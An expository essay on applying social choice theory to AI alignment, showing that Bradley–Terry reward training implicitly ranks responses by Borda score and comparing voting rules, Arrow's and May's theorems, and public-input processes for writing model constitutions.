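# Criteria for Choosing the Rule That Combines People's Judgments into an AI System's Shared Behavior

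## What is decided when many people's judgments shape one AI system

The language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is one trained system that answers many people. They disagree about what makes a good answer, including how frank it should be on a contested political question, when the model should refuse, and how much warning belongs in medical advice. Someone has to combine these conflicting judgments into one pattern of behavior, and there is more than one defensible way to do it. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, have compared such methods since Borda and Condorcet wrote about elections in eighteenth-century France, but have only recently applied the theory to AI. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) made the general case for this application in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with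 Diverse Human Feedback*, drawing on a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023.

Users don't have to agree on everything. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or outside developer can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. For example, a model will generally roast a user who asks for it, but it should refuse to help anyone make a bomb. Shared behavior includes both, since hard rules bind everyone and defaults affect everyone who doesn't change them. Personalization reduces how much users need to agree on, but somebody still has to pick the defaults and decide how far users may change them.

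### Two routes from people to the model

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works from people's reactions to concrete responses. It starts from a reference model, which can already write fluently and follow instructions. Raters, the people whose judgments the developer collects, see a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each response a score. In the usual method, Bradley–Terry training, the chance that response $y$ beats response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

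$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point higher has about a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the model (called the "policy") to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

That last step can magnify small differences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states that, at the step's ideal end point, the new model's probability for a response is proportional to the reference model's probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, a 0.3-point lead multiplies the odds of one response against another by about 20.

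Nobody votes in this process, but when 60 percent of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 percent a gentle one, the reward model still gives each answer a single score. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method treats such a split as noise around a truth that all raters share. Where the disagreement is real, fitting the scores in effect settles it, so a developer who has never thought about voting rules has still applied one. In the Bradley–Terry case, that rule is close to the Borda count defined below. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference training as one of several components that now follow a model's initial training, alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a program can verify. Human judgments matter most where no such check exists, which is also where people tend to disagree.

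The other route is a written document. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model compares pairs of responses against them. The language model's choices then replace the raters' comparisons as training data for the reward model. Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and describes a related practice, in which Claude uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses.

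When a company writes a document describing how its AI system should behave, people disagree about what the document should contain, and somebody must combine their views. At Anthropic and OpenAI, staff do most of this. Anthropic wrote its constitution with feedback from outside experts. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text.

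In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used an explicit rule to choose the statements in a chatbot's constitution. A representative sample of 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on the statements in the pool. The team removed duplicates and unusable entries and sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90 percent agreement in one group and 80 percent in the other scores 0.72, just below the 0.723 cutoff for entering the constitution.

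The routes can also be combined, as in the study reported in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of several prompts. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for places where the rankings departed from the Model Spec and drafted changes to its text. OpenAI then reviewed the changes internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. That review is part of the rule OpenAI applied, because OpenAI could still have turned down a view that every participant shared.

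### Options, profiles, rules and axioms

Comparing such different procedures requires a few abstract terms. An option is anything the rule chooses among, such as a response to a prompt, a written principle or a whole policy. Conitzer and colleagues also consider treating every possible setting of a network's weights as an option, but reject this as conceptually intractable. They consider treating probability distributions over responses as options too, which suits a model that already answers partly at random. A profile is the full set of raters' judgments about the options. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns one choice, ranking, score or probability distribution. The designer usually has to pick the rule before the judgments come in, so it must work for profiles that nobody has seen yet.

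An axiom is a precisely stated property that a rule either always has or sometimes violates. One example is Pareto optimality, which requires the rule to rank one option above another if every rater prefers the first. A designer can reasonably reject an axiom, although the word misleadingly suggests a self-evident truth. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who introduced the approach, took his own conditions to be "value judgments", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

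Five well-known rules take rankings as their input:

- Plurality looks only at first places. The option that the most raters put first wins.
- The Borda count gives points for position. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0, and the highest total wins.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to each rater's next choice, and repeats. Options rank in reverse order of elimination.
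- Ranked pairs takes a majority vote on every pair of options. It then accepts the results one by one, from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any result that would contradict those it has already accepted.
- Copeland takes the same pairwise votes and ranks each option by how many it wins.

### One profile, several answers

Conitzer and colleagues use a profile of 23 raters to show how far such rules can diverge. Here, A, B and C stand for three candidate replies to the same prompt.

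| Number of raters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count ranks C first with 25 points, B second with 24, and A third with 20. C has 6 first places and 13 second places, B has 9 and 6, and A has 8 and 4.

Instant runoff first counts only first places: 9 for B, 8 for A and 6 for C. This eliminates C, the Borda winner. Four of C's six raters rank A next and two rank B next, so A beats B by 12 to 11. The final ranking is A, B, C, the reverse of the Borda ranking.

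Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Ranked pairs first accepts C over A, which has the largest margin, and then B over C. Those two results place B above A, so it skips the narrow majority for A over B, and the final ranking is B, C, A. Plurality also ranks B first but puts A second. Copeland returns a three-way tie because each option wins one contest and loses one.

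Each of the three replies therefore comes first under at least one respectable rule, even though the opinions are the same. This happens because the majority preferences form a cycle. An option that a majority prefers to each of the others is called a Condorcet winner, and these rankings have none. Condorcet showed in 1785 that three people are enough to produce such a cycle. If they rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

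When the majorities form a cycle, any ranking must overrule at least one of them, and the rules differ in which ones they overrule. Ranked pairs overrules the smallest, the 12 raters who prefer A to B. Instant runoff overrules the largest, the 15 who prefer C to A. The Borda count overrules two, A over B and B over C, but only 4 raters put its winner, C, last, compared with 8 for B and 11 for A. Further counting can't settle whether wide acceptability is a better claim to first place than winning by the larger margins.

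A textbook profile does not show that real raters produce cycles all the time. When nearly all raters agree on a ranking, these rules will normally agree too, so the choice among them hardly matters. The choice matters on contested questions, and OpenAI acknowledges in the account of its study that participants' disagreements expose divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone".

### Arrow's theorem

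One might hope for a cleverer rule that escapes these trade-offs. Arrow proved in 1951 that, for one natural list of requirements, none exists. In their modern form there are five:

- The rule accepts every possible profile of rankings (unrestricted domain).
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If every rater prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher (Pareto optimality).
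- How the rule orders two options depends only on how the raters order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, meaning a rater whose every strict preference becomes the group's whatever the others say (nondictatorship).

With three or more options and a finite number of raters, no rule satisfies all five.

Independence is the least familiar of these, and the 23 raters can illustrate a violation. Suppose two of the nine who answered B, C, A switch to B, A, C. C drops from 25 Borda points to 23, while B stays at 24 and takes first place. The Borda count has reversed B and C even though no rater changed their view of B against C.

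A standard proof shows why the conditions conflict. Call a group of raters decisive if the rule follows the group whenever its members agree on a pair of options. By Pareto optimality, all the raters together are decisive. Now take any decisive group of two or more and split it in two. Let one part rank three options ABC, the other BCA, and everyone outside the group CAB, which is Condorcet's cycle again. The whole group prefers B to C, so the rule must rank B above C. If the rule ranks A at least as high as B, it also ranks A above C, which only the first part wanted. If it ranks B above A, only the second part wanted that. Either way, one part gets its way on some pair against everyone else, and by independence it will do so whenever the votes on that pair are the same. A further step, omitted here, extends this power to every pair, making that part decisive. Repeating the split therefore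 reduces the decisive group to one person.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that any voting rule for designing an AI system that is Pareto optimal, transitive and independent must give all authority to a single rater. This is correct, but it does not make existing reward models dictatorships. A reward model assigns numbers to responses, so preference training always produces a transitive ordering. Bradley–Terry training gives up independence instead, at least in the idealized case where it reproduces the Borda ranking.

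Conitzer and colleagues think anyone who works with rankings should weaken the independence condition, and the case for that is fairly strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the political theorist Gerry Mackie that, in the 2000 US presidential election, independence would make the collective ranking of Gore against Bush ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot and hardly irrelevant. But Iain McLean defends the condition, arguing that rules without it are open to gross manipulation. Relaxing the requirement of an ordering looks less promising. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if a designer lets only the group's ties be intransitive and keeps Arrow's other conditions, the result is an oligarchy in which each member holds a veto.

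Each way around the theorem has a drawback. One way is to rely on structure in the raters' opinions. Suppose the candidate replies differ only in how cautious they are, and each rater has an ideal level of caution and likes a reply less the further it is from that level on either side. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of raters, pairwise majorities then never cycle and the median rater's ideal wins. But replies to a hard political question probably differ in more than one way, and then pairwise majorities are not guaranteed to produce an ordering.

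Another way is to collect more than rankings. If raters grade each reply as good, acceptable or poor, ranking the replies by their median grade satisfies all five conditions, restated for grades. This works only if "good" means roughly the same thing to different raters; if their thresholds can differ widely, a similar impossibility result applies. Ordinary pairwise comparisons do not record grades. A designer can also use a rule that returns a probability distribution over options instead of a ranking, as a maximal lottery does, but this leaves some of the result to chance.

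So the theorem leaves many usable rules, and a designer choosing among them has to decide which criteria to give up. Arrow's five are not the only criteria to consider. They forbid a dictator but allow one rater's judgment to count ten times as much as another's. They also don't cover raters who misreport their views, or raters who have each seen only a few of the options.

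## Identifying the rule that a training method already applies

Before comparing alternatives, a designer needs to know which aggregation rule the current training method applies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats loss functions, the quantities that training minimizes, as implicit aggregation rules. For the most common loss, a theorem identifies the rule exactly, at least under ideal conditions.

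### Why Bradley–Terry training ranks by Borda score

Take one prompt and a set of candidate responses, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer response $y$ to response $z$. The Borda score of $y$ is the average of that share over opponents $z$ drawn at random from the set (a response drawn against itself counts as a tie):

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z[P(y \succ z)]$$

This is the Borda count in another form. In the profile of 23 raters, C gets 25 points, one for each of the 15 raters who preferred it to A and one for each of the 10 who preferred it to B.

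Now suppose that training has unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and can give each response any score at all. The theorem states that Bradley–Terry training then scores $y$ above $y'$ exactly when $B(y) > B(y')$. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry win chance at a score difference of $t$. Training looks for the scores $r$ that minimize

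$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\left[P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right]$$

At the minimum, a tiny change to any single score leaves the loss where it was. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))] = \mathbb{E}_z[P(y \succ z)] = B(y)$$

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict for $y$, and the right side is its actual win rate among the raters. So the fitted scores match every response's overall win rate, even if they mispredict particular matchups.

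With the fitted scores held fixed, let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ be the average win rate of a response with score $t$. This function is strictly increasing, and $B(y) = f(r(y))$ for every response $y$, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

This argument doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to describe the raters accurately, but it took a long time for anyone to make that explicit. Ernst Zermelo derived the win-rate equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rederived it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. According to Halpern and colleagues, all of them assumed that the preference shares came from a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw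 and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to training language models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' version covers any "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as differences between people or the instructions given to raters. In a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, half the comparisons record which response is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1 percent for the combined model. A team that pools labels collected under different instructions is in effect using a Borda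 count to combine those instructions, weighted by the number of labels collected under each.

The theorem describes an idealized fit. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and a neural network can't score each response independently of the others, which causes failures that the Borda count itself doesn't have. A response's Borda score also depends on which responses it was compared with, so near-duplicates in the candidate set can change it. The reference model still affects how often the trained model gives any particular answer.

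### What the Borda count rewards

A response does well under the Borda count if most raters place it above most of the alternatives. The method uses only the response's position in each rater's ranking, so a strong preference counts no more than a mild one that produces the same position. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. They also report the classic complaint, made by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki among others, that the Borda count favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

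A synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Every rater values an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 up, half the raters value an option at twice its number and half value it at zero. The average value keeps rising up to 1, but the Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the raters now put the option at the bottom. The option at 1 has the highest average value but the same Borda score as an option that everyone values at 0.45. Scores fitted by ordinary preference training followed the Borda scores closely.

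This confirms the theorem, but it doesn't establish that real chatbots are bland because of the Borda count. If raters like cautious answers, most rules would select them. The pull toward compromise also isn't always a defect. A default that reaches everyone should arguably be one that few people find intolerable, though compromise is harder to defend for poetry or satire.

The more worrying case is an answer that matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Poorer students may then lose the information they most needed, for the sake of a small convenience to the majority. A different way of fitting the scores wouldn't reliably solve this,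 since the researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also acknowledge that weighting strong feelings more heavily can put the most extreme raters in charge.

### How majority labels change the rule

Many teams collect several judgments of the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, discarding the split as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that doing this before Bradley–Terry training changes the rule to Copeland's. The theorem explains why. Once every label records a majority, each share $P(y \succ z)$ is 1 or 0, leaving ties aside. If all opponents are equally likely, the average of those shares is the fraction of opponents that $y$ beats by majority vote, and Copeland's rule ranks by that fraction.

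Five raters are enough to separate the two rules:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

The Borda order is B, A, C, with 7, 6 and 2 points. Solving the win-rate equations for this profile gives Bradley–Terry scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that A beats B only 42 percent of the time, although 60 percent of the raters prefer A. B's score is about 0.3 higher than A's, the same gap that multiplied the odds by about 20 when the penalty for straying from the reference model was weak.

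With majority labels, A beats both of the others and B beats C, so the Copeland order is A, B, C. A is the Condorcet winner, and Borda puts it second because two of the five raters place it last. (When the majorities form a perfect ranking, as here, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so there are no best finite scores. A small penalty on large scores solves this. Siththaranjan and colleagues include one, and prove the Borda theorem with it in place.)

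Neither label format gives a designer pure Copeland in practice, because panels are small. Suppose the raters come from a large population divided three to two in the way the table shows. A random panel of three will return the majority's preference for A over B, or for A over C, about 65 percent of the time, and a panel of five about 68 percent. A overtakes B in the Borda scores computed from those labels once that rate passes two thirds. So B comes first with panels of three and A with panels of five, even though nobody's opinion has changed and the team probably thought of panel size as a question of data quality.

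To identify the rule, the designer has to read the training code and also find out how many people judged each pair, what happened to their disagreements, and how the team picked the pairs.

### The rule behind a public constitution

Written principles raise the same problem, although someone may have published a formula. Huang and colleagues published one for the chatbot constitution they built from public votes, but it covers only one step in a longer process, and the other steps also affected the result.

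The team recruited through a survey company and matched its sample to American adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, because the company's tools didn't allow it. The team screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. To reduce repeats and nonsense, each person had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The team supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.

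Moderators reduced the statements to 275 using criteria set in advance, which also excluded anything they judged irrelevant. For example, the team excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of doing so. The reason was sensible, but the exclusion meant that participants could not vote the statement into the constitution.

The team then applied the published formula, group-aware consensus, which multiplies the two opinion groups' shares of agreement. Scores across all statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The cutoff of 0.723 came from the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not from a view about how much agreement a principle needs. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring statements until it also had 95, and it would have included less popular statements if the constitution had been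 longer. The team wanted the two documents to be comparable and worried that a very different length might disrupt training.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which is half right. Everything in the constitution had a large majority behind it, because a statement can't reach 0.723 without at least that share of agreement in both groups. But a large majority wasn't sufficient. The groups had 708 and 386 members (which adds up to more than the 1,002 reported participants). A statement with 98 percent agreement in the larger group and 70 percent in the smaller would have about 88 percent support overall, but it would score 0.69 and fail. A statement with 86 percent agreement in both groups would score 0.74 and get in. By withholding agreement, just over a quarter of the smaller group, or about a tenth of everyone, could block a statement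 that all the others supported.

After selection, staff merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that". Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that this produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own set. Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model, so training applied a second aggregation rule, which has to be inferred. Constitutional AI normally draws one principle at random for each comparison, and the reward model isn't given that principle. By the Borda theorem, the reward model should then rank responses roughly as a Borda vote would if each principle were a voter. If so, merging duplicates is important, because a principle that appears twice counts twice. The team merged them to avoid giving some ideas arbitrary extra weight.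 Anthropic's existing constitution had no such correction, and the word "harmless" occurs in it six times.

The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The model trained on the public one showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and scored about the same in mathematics and general knowledge. It is unclear how much the formula contributed to these results, because the team trained no model on the statements that a simple vote count would have selected. The formula may have contributed little, because participants agreed with each other about most statements. For the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points.

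### Public input with no published formula

OpenAI's 2025 study of its Model Spec is harder to describe as a rule. Each participant ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and found that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

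The company tried two ways of turning those gaps into new text. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, a step no formula can describe, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a reasoning model drafted changes, tested them, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI gives no formula for closeness. If it means the share of pairwise judgments that a ranking matches, the procedure favors the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments, as Kemeny's rule does. In the five-rater example, that ranking is A, B, C, which matches 11 of the 15 pairwise judgments, while the Borda order matches 10. So the automated method probably favored majorities where ordinary preference training would favor compromise.

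In its internal review, OpenAI weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI said that the higher a provision stands in the Spec's hierarchy, the less likely public input is to change it. It set no level of support at which a change would be adopted. It also didn't show participants the final wording, so it can't say whether they would have recognized their views in it.

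*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same participants, is much more explicit. It published the criteria that people had used to judge responses, along with formulas for combining them. Participants had rated each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average gets a weight of $5 \times 2 = 10$. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 also gets a weight of $10 \times 1 = 10$, because nobody else saw it. The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict or repeat each other.

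To check these scores, the researchers also made a single crowd ranking by averaging each response's position in people's rankings. When everyone ranks the same responses, this gives the same order as the Borda count, though the researchers don't use that name. The study therefore applied two rules to the same people, and the results often differed. On the original responses, the criteria scores and the average-position ranking agreed on 61 percent of pairs for the full version and 58 percent for the short one, compared with 50 percent by chance. Agreement rose to about 75 percent on a later set of rewritten responses. Some of the mismatch must come from missing or badly worded criteria, but Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences, and they offer the scores as a research tool rather than a way to set policy.

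There is less to calculate in Anthropic's more recent work. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors, and the natural inference is that the authors used their own judgment to do the combining. Anthropic also surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and weighted the answers to be nationally representative, but it presents the survey as a way to track attitudes to AI over time, which is different from choosing principles.

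Deliberation can make the rule even harder to identify. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tests a process in which AI agents negotiate over AI policy, each on behalf of one person. The 746 participants rated it fairer than giving their views to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves. Because there is no vote to count, measuring each person's weight requires changing an agent's instructions and seeing how much the policy changes. When the researchers did this, agents told to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence.

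## Drawing up the criteria: what carries over from political elections and what does not

Most criteria for aggregation rules come from the study of elections, and the simplest election has two options. Suppose a developer asks raters whether a model should share an opinion on abortion when a user asks for one, or decline. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proposed conditions for a rule that settles such a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists four:

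- The rule accepts every possible combination of votes (universal domain).
- It makes no difference who cast which vote (anonymity).
- If every rater switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If some raters move toward an option and nobody moves away from it, the result never moves the other way, and a tie turns into a win for that option (positive responsiveness).

Majority rule satisfies all four, and May proved that no other rule does. *May's Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Georgia, shows why with seven voters, three on each side and one who abstains. If the rule picked "share" and everyone who voted then switched sides, neutrality would require the result to become "decline". But the count would still be three to three with one abstention, so anonymity would require the result to stay the same. Both conditions can hold only if the rule declares a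 tie. If the seventh voter then picks a side, positive responsiveness makes that side win, and gaining more votes can't make it lose.

The theorem shows what other rules give up. Weighted votes violate anonymity. A two-thirds requirement for changing an existing policy violates neutrality, because it favors the policy already in place. That can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable for a jury to presume a defendant innocent. The cutoff for Huang and colleagues' public constitution similarly favored leaving statements out.

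Anonymity and neutrality can conflict even in very small groups. In *Voting Rules*, Endriss (2024) gives students an exercise with two voters and two options. If the voters disagree, any rule that names a single winner must favor one of the voters or one of the options.

With more than two options, the rule that these conditions single out depends on the ballot. Goodin and List, in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, proved that if each voter names just one option, May's conditions lead to plurality. For fuller preferences, Dasgupta and Maskin use a longer list of conditions, including Pareto optimality, independence of irrelevant alternatives and strategyproofness (no voter gains by misreporting). They show that on any range of opinions where some rule satisfies the whole list, majority rule is the only one that does. This is a good argument for majority rule when opinions line up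 on a single scale, but it doesn't help when majorities form a cycle.

### Five lists for AI

Since 2024, at least five groups of researchers have proposed criteria for choosing the rule that combines people's judgments in an AI system. None of them names neutrality, one of May's two conditions of equal treatment. Two groups discuss the other condition, anonymity, and both question whether it should carry over from elections, since some raters may know more or have more at stake.

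*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) stays closest to election theory. Its main criteria are Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists. The paper adds majority consistency (an option that most raters rank first must come first) and winner monotonicity (if a rater moves the winning option up, it still wins).

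Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, drop majority consistency and the requirement that a rule never produce ties, because preference training isn't meant to choose a single winner. Whether they are right to drop majority consistency depends on the set of options. Participants in OpenAI's study ranked four responses to a prompt, so each had a first choice and the criterion made sense for those four. But nobody has a first choice among everything a model could write, or at least none that a developer could find out.

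Dai and Fleisig also rewrite three election criteria so that they apply to scores:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option by more than a chosen margin, its score must be higher by more than that margin.
- Consistency: if the rule scores one option above another for every sufficiently large group of raters, it must do so for all of them together.
- Condorcet consistency: if people prefer one option *on average*, its score must be higher.

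The last of these criteria changes the meaning of the original. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A by one point and 40 percent prefer B by two, B leads by 0.2 points on average. The criterion then requires B to score higher, although most people prefer A. Dai and Fleisig say the average captures the idea of majority preference, but it reflects total welfare, so Condorcet's name can mislead people who adopt the criterion.

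Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply the axioms to the whole deployed system. They model it as a function that takes a user's input and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the system, and returns an output. They list anonymity, participation, unanimity, Pareto efficiency, a majority criterion and fairness over time. The majority criterion needs to be changed because it forbids an output whenever a majority prefers another available one. For the 23 raters whose majorities formed a cycle, it forbids all three replies. The usual election version requires only that an option win if more than half the voters rank it first, and some rule can always satisfy that.

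Conitzer and colleagues argue that the right criteria depend on the setting. For example, a rule that stops people from gaining by voting through several accounts matters online but not in a faculty meeting where everyone votes by raising a hand. They single out strategic voting and clones (near-identical options) as concerns for AI. Dai and Fleisig, by contrast, consider strategic voting less pressing when there are very many options and the output is a scoring function.

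They also propose that the input itself should be natural for people to give, informative about what they value, and usable for training. Sorting responses alphabetically would be natural and usable, but it would reveal nothing about people's values. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* likewise starts its comparison of election methods with practical matters such as ease of use and legality.) In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues thought that open-ended comments were not usable for training. That is less true now that language models can process them, as one did with participants' written reasons in OpenAI's study.

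Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask what an "alignment target" should be like. This is their term for whatever people's input produces and training then aims at, such as a constitution or a set of comparisons. They have six criteria:

- Fine-grained: it gives real guidance in particular situations.
- Generalizable: it carries over to situations that nobody considered.
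- Scalable: it gets better as more people contribute.
- Robust: a resourceful outsider can't easily influence it.
- Legitimate: the people affected recognize and endorse its values.
- Auditable: people can examine where it came from and which values shaped a given answer.

These criteria are matters of degree, so nobody can prove that a rule satisfies them, as one can with an axiom. But they reveal failures that the axioms miss. For example, the public constitution process produced the statement "The AI should always do the right thing". Everyone could agree with it, and a rule that adopted it could satisfy every unanimity and majority criterion above, even though the statement gives the model no guidance on what to do.

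Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that voting is not scalable in their sense, partly because the largest votes tend to offer the fewest options. This seems to be mostly a result of how people have designed ballots, since participants in the public constitution process could add their own statements. Their better argument is that people learn, so the most popular value may not yet be the wisest one. Their own method asks participants which of two values is wiser in a given situation. They contrast this method with aggregation, but it still needs an aggregation rule to combine the answers.

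### Participation, and equal treatment that means nothing

Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone. If nobody's judgment affects the result, swapping two people's judgments doesn't affect it either. So they look for criteria that guarantee people some influence, starting with participation, which means that someone never gets a result they like less by submitting their judgments than by staying away.

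Some well-known election methods violate this. Endriss (2021), in *Voting Rules and Characterisation Results*, notes that under instant runoff, a voter can do better by abstaining than by voting for their favorite. This is the "no-show paradox", and 15 raters are enough to produce it:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | A | B |

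B has the fewest first places, so the rule eliminates it, and C then beats A by 10 to 5. The five raters who put A first get their last choice. If two of them had stayed away, A would have had the fewest first places. Its three remaining votes would have gone to B, and B would have beaten C by 7 to 6. The two absentees prefer B to C, so voting hurt them. One absence is enough if the rule breaks the resulting tie between A and B against A. The Borda count can't cause this problem, because a rater's ranking gives more points to an option they prefer than to one they like less.

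AI adds another way for participation to fail. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a system may use people's stated preferences to serve its main objective at their expense. For example, if users report how much advertising they can tolerate, the system may show them exactly that much.

Satisfying the participation criterion still doesn't guarantee that people have influence. A system that ignores everyone satisfies both participation and strategyproofness, because neither staying away nor misreporting a preference changes the result. To rule out such a system, a designer needs a criterion that ties the result to what people want, such as positive responsiveness or Pareto optimality. A system violates Pareto optimality, for example, if it returns the default when everyone prefers another available output.

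Bachmann and colleagues apply the criterion only to "available" outputs, meaning those the system can return, because its task may impose limits that people don't know about. This is sensible, but a developer who controls the limits can satisfy the criterion by excluding whatever people would have preferred.

### Where an AI system differs from an election

In a typical election, voters choose from a closed list of candidates, and the count settles who wins. Preference training works differently at almost every step, which changes what the criteria have to do:

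| Criterion | Role in an election | Role for a shared AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | One person, one vote | Disputed, and empty without a criterion of influence |
| Neutrality | No candidate has a head start | Hard to apply when there is no fixed list of options |
| Pareto optimality | A minimum that standard methods meet | Has to cover answers and people outside the training data |
| Majority criteria | Protect the majority's favorite candidate | Apply to pairs or short lists of answers |
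| Participation | Voting never backfires | Also forbids using people's input against them |
| Strategyproofness | A standard concern | Disputed |
| A single winner | Needed to fill an office | Optional, since a model can vary its answers |
| Generalization | Not needed | Essential |
| Final-policy requirement | Not needed, since the count decides | Criteria must hold for the trained model's answers |
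| Fairness over time | Secondary in a single election | Important, since the system makes many related decisions |

**Options.** Language models write most of the options and can always write more. Neutrality requires that if two options swap names, they also swap places in the result. This is simple to apply to a fixed list of candidates, but not to a sample of responses, because the model could have produced a different sample. A rule can treat every response in the sample equally and still favor an answer that appears in many near-identical versions. Pareto optimality also becomes weaker, because the rule can't select a response that everyone would have preferred if the model never produced it. As a partial remedy, Conitzer and colleagues mention letting raters write the response they want.

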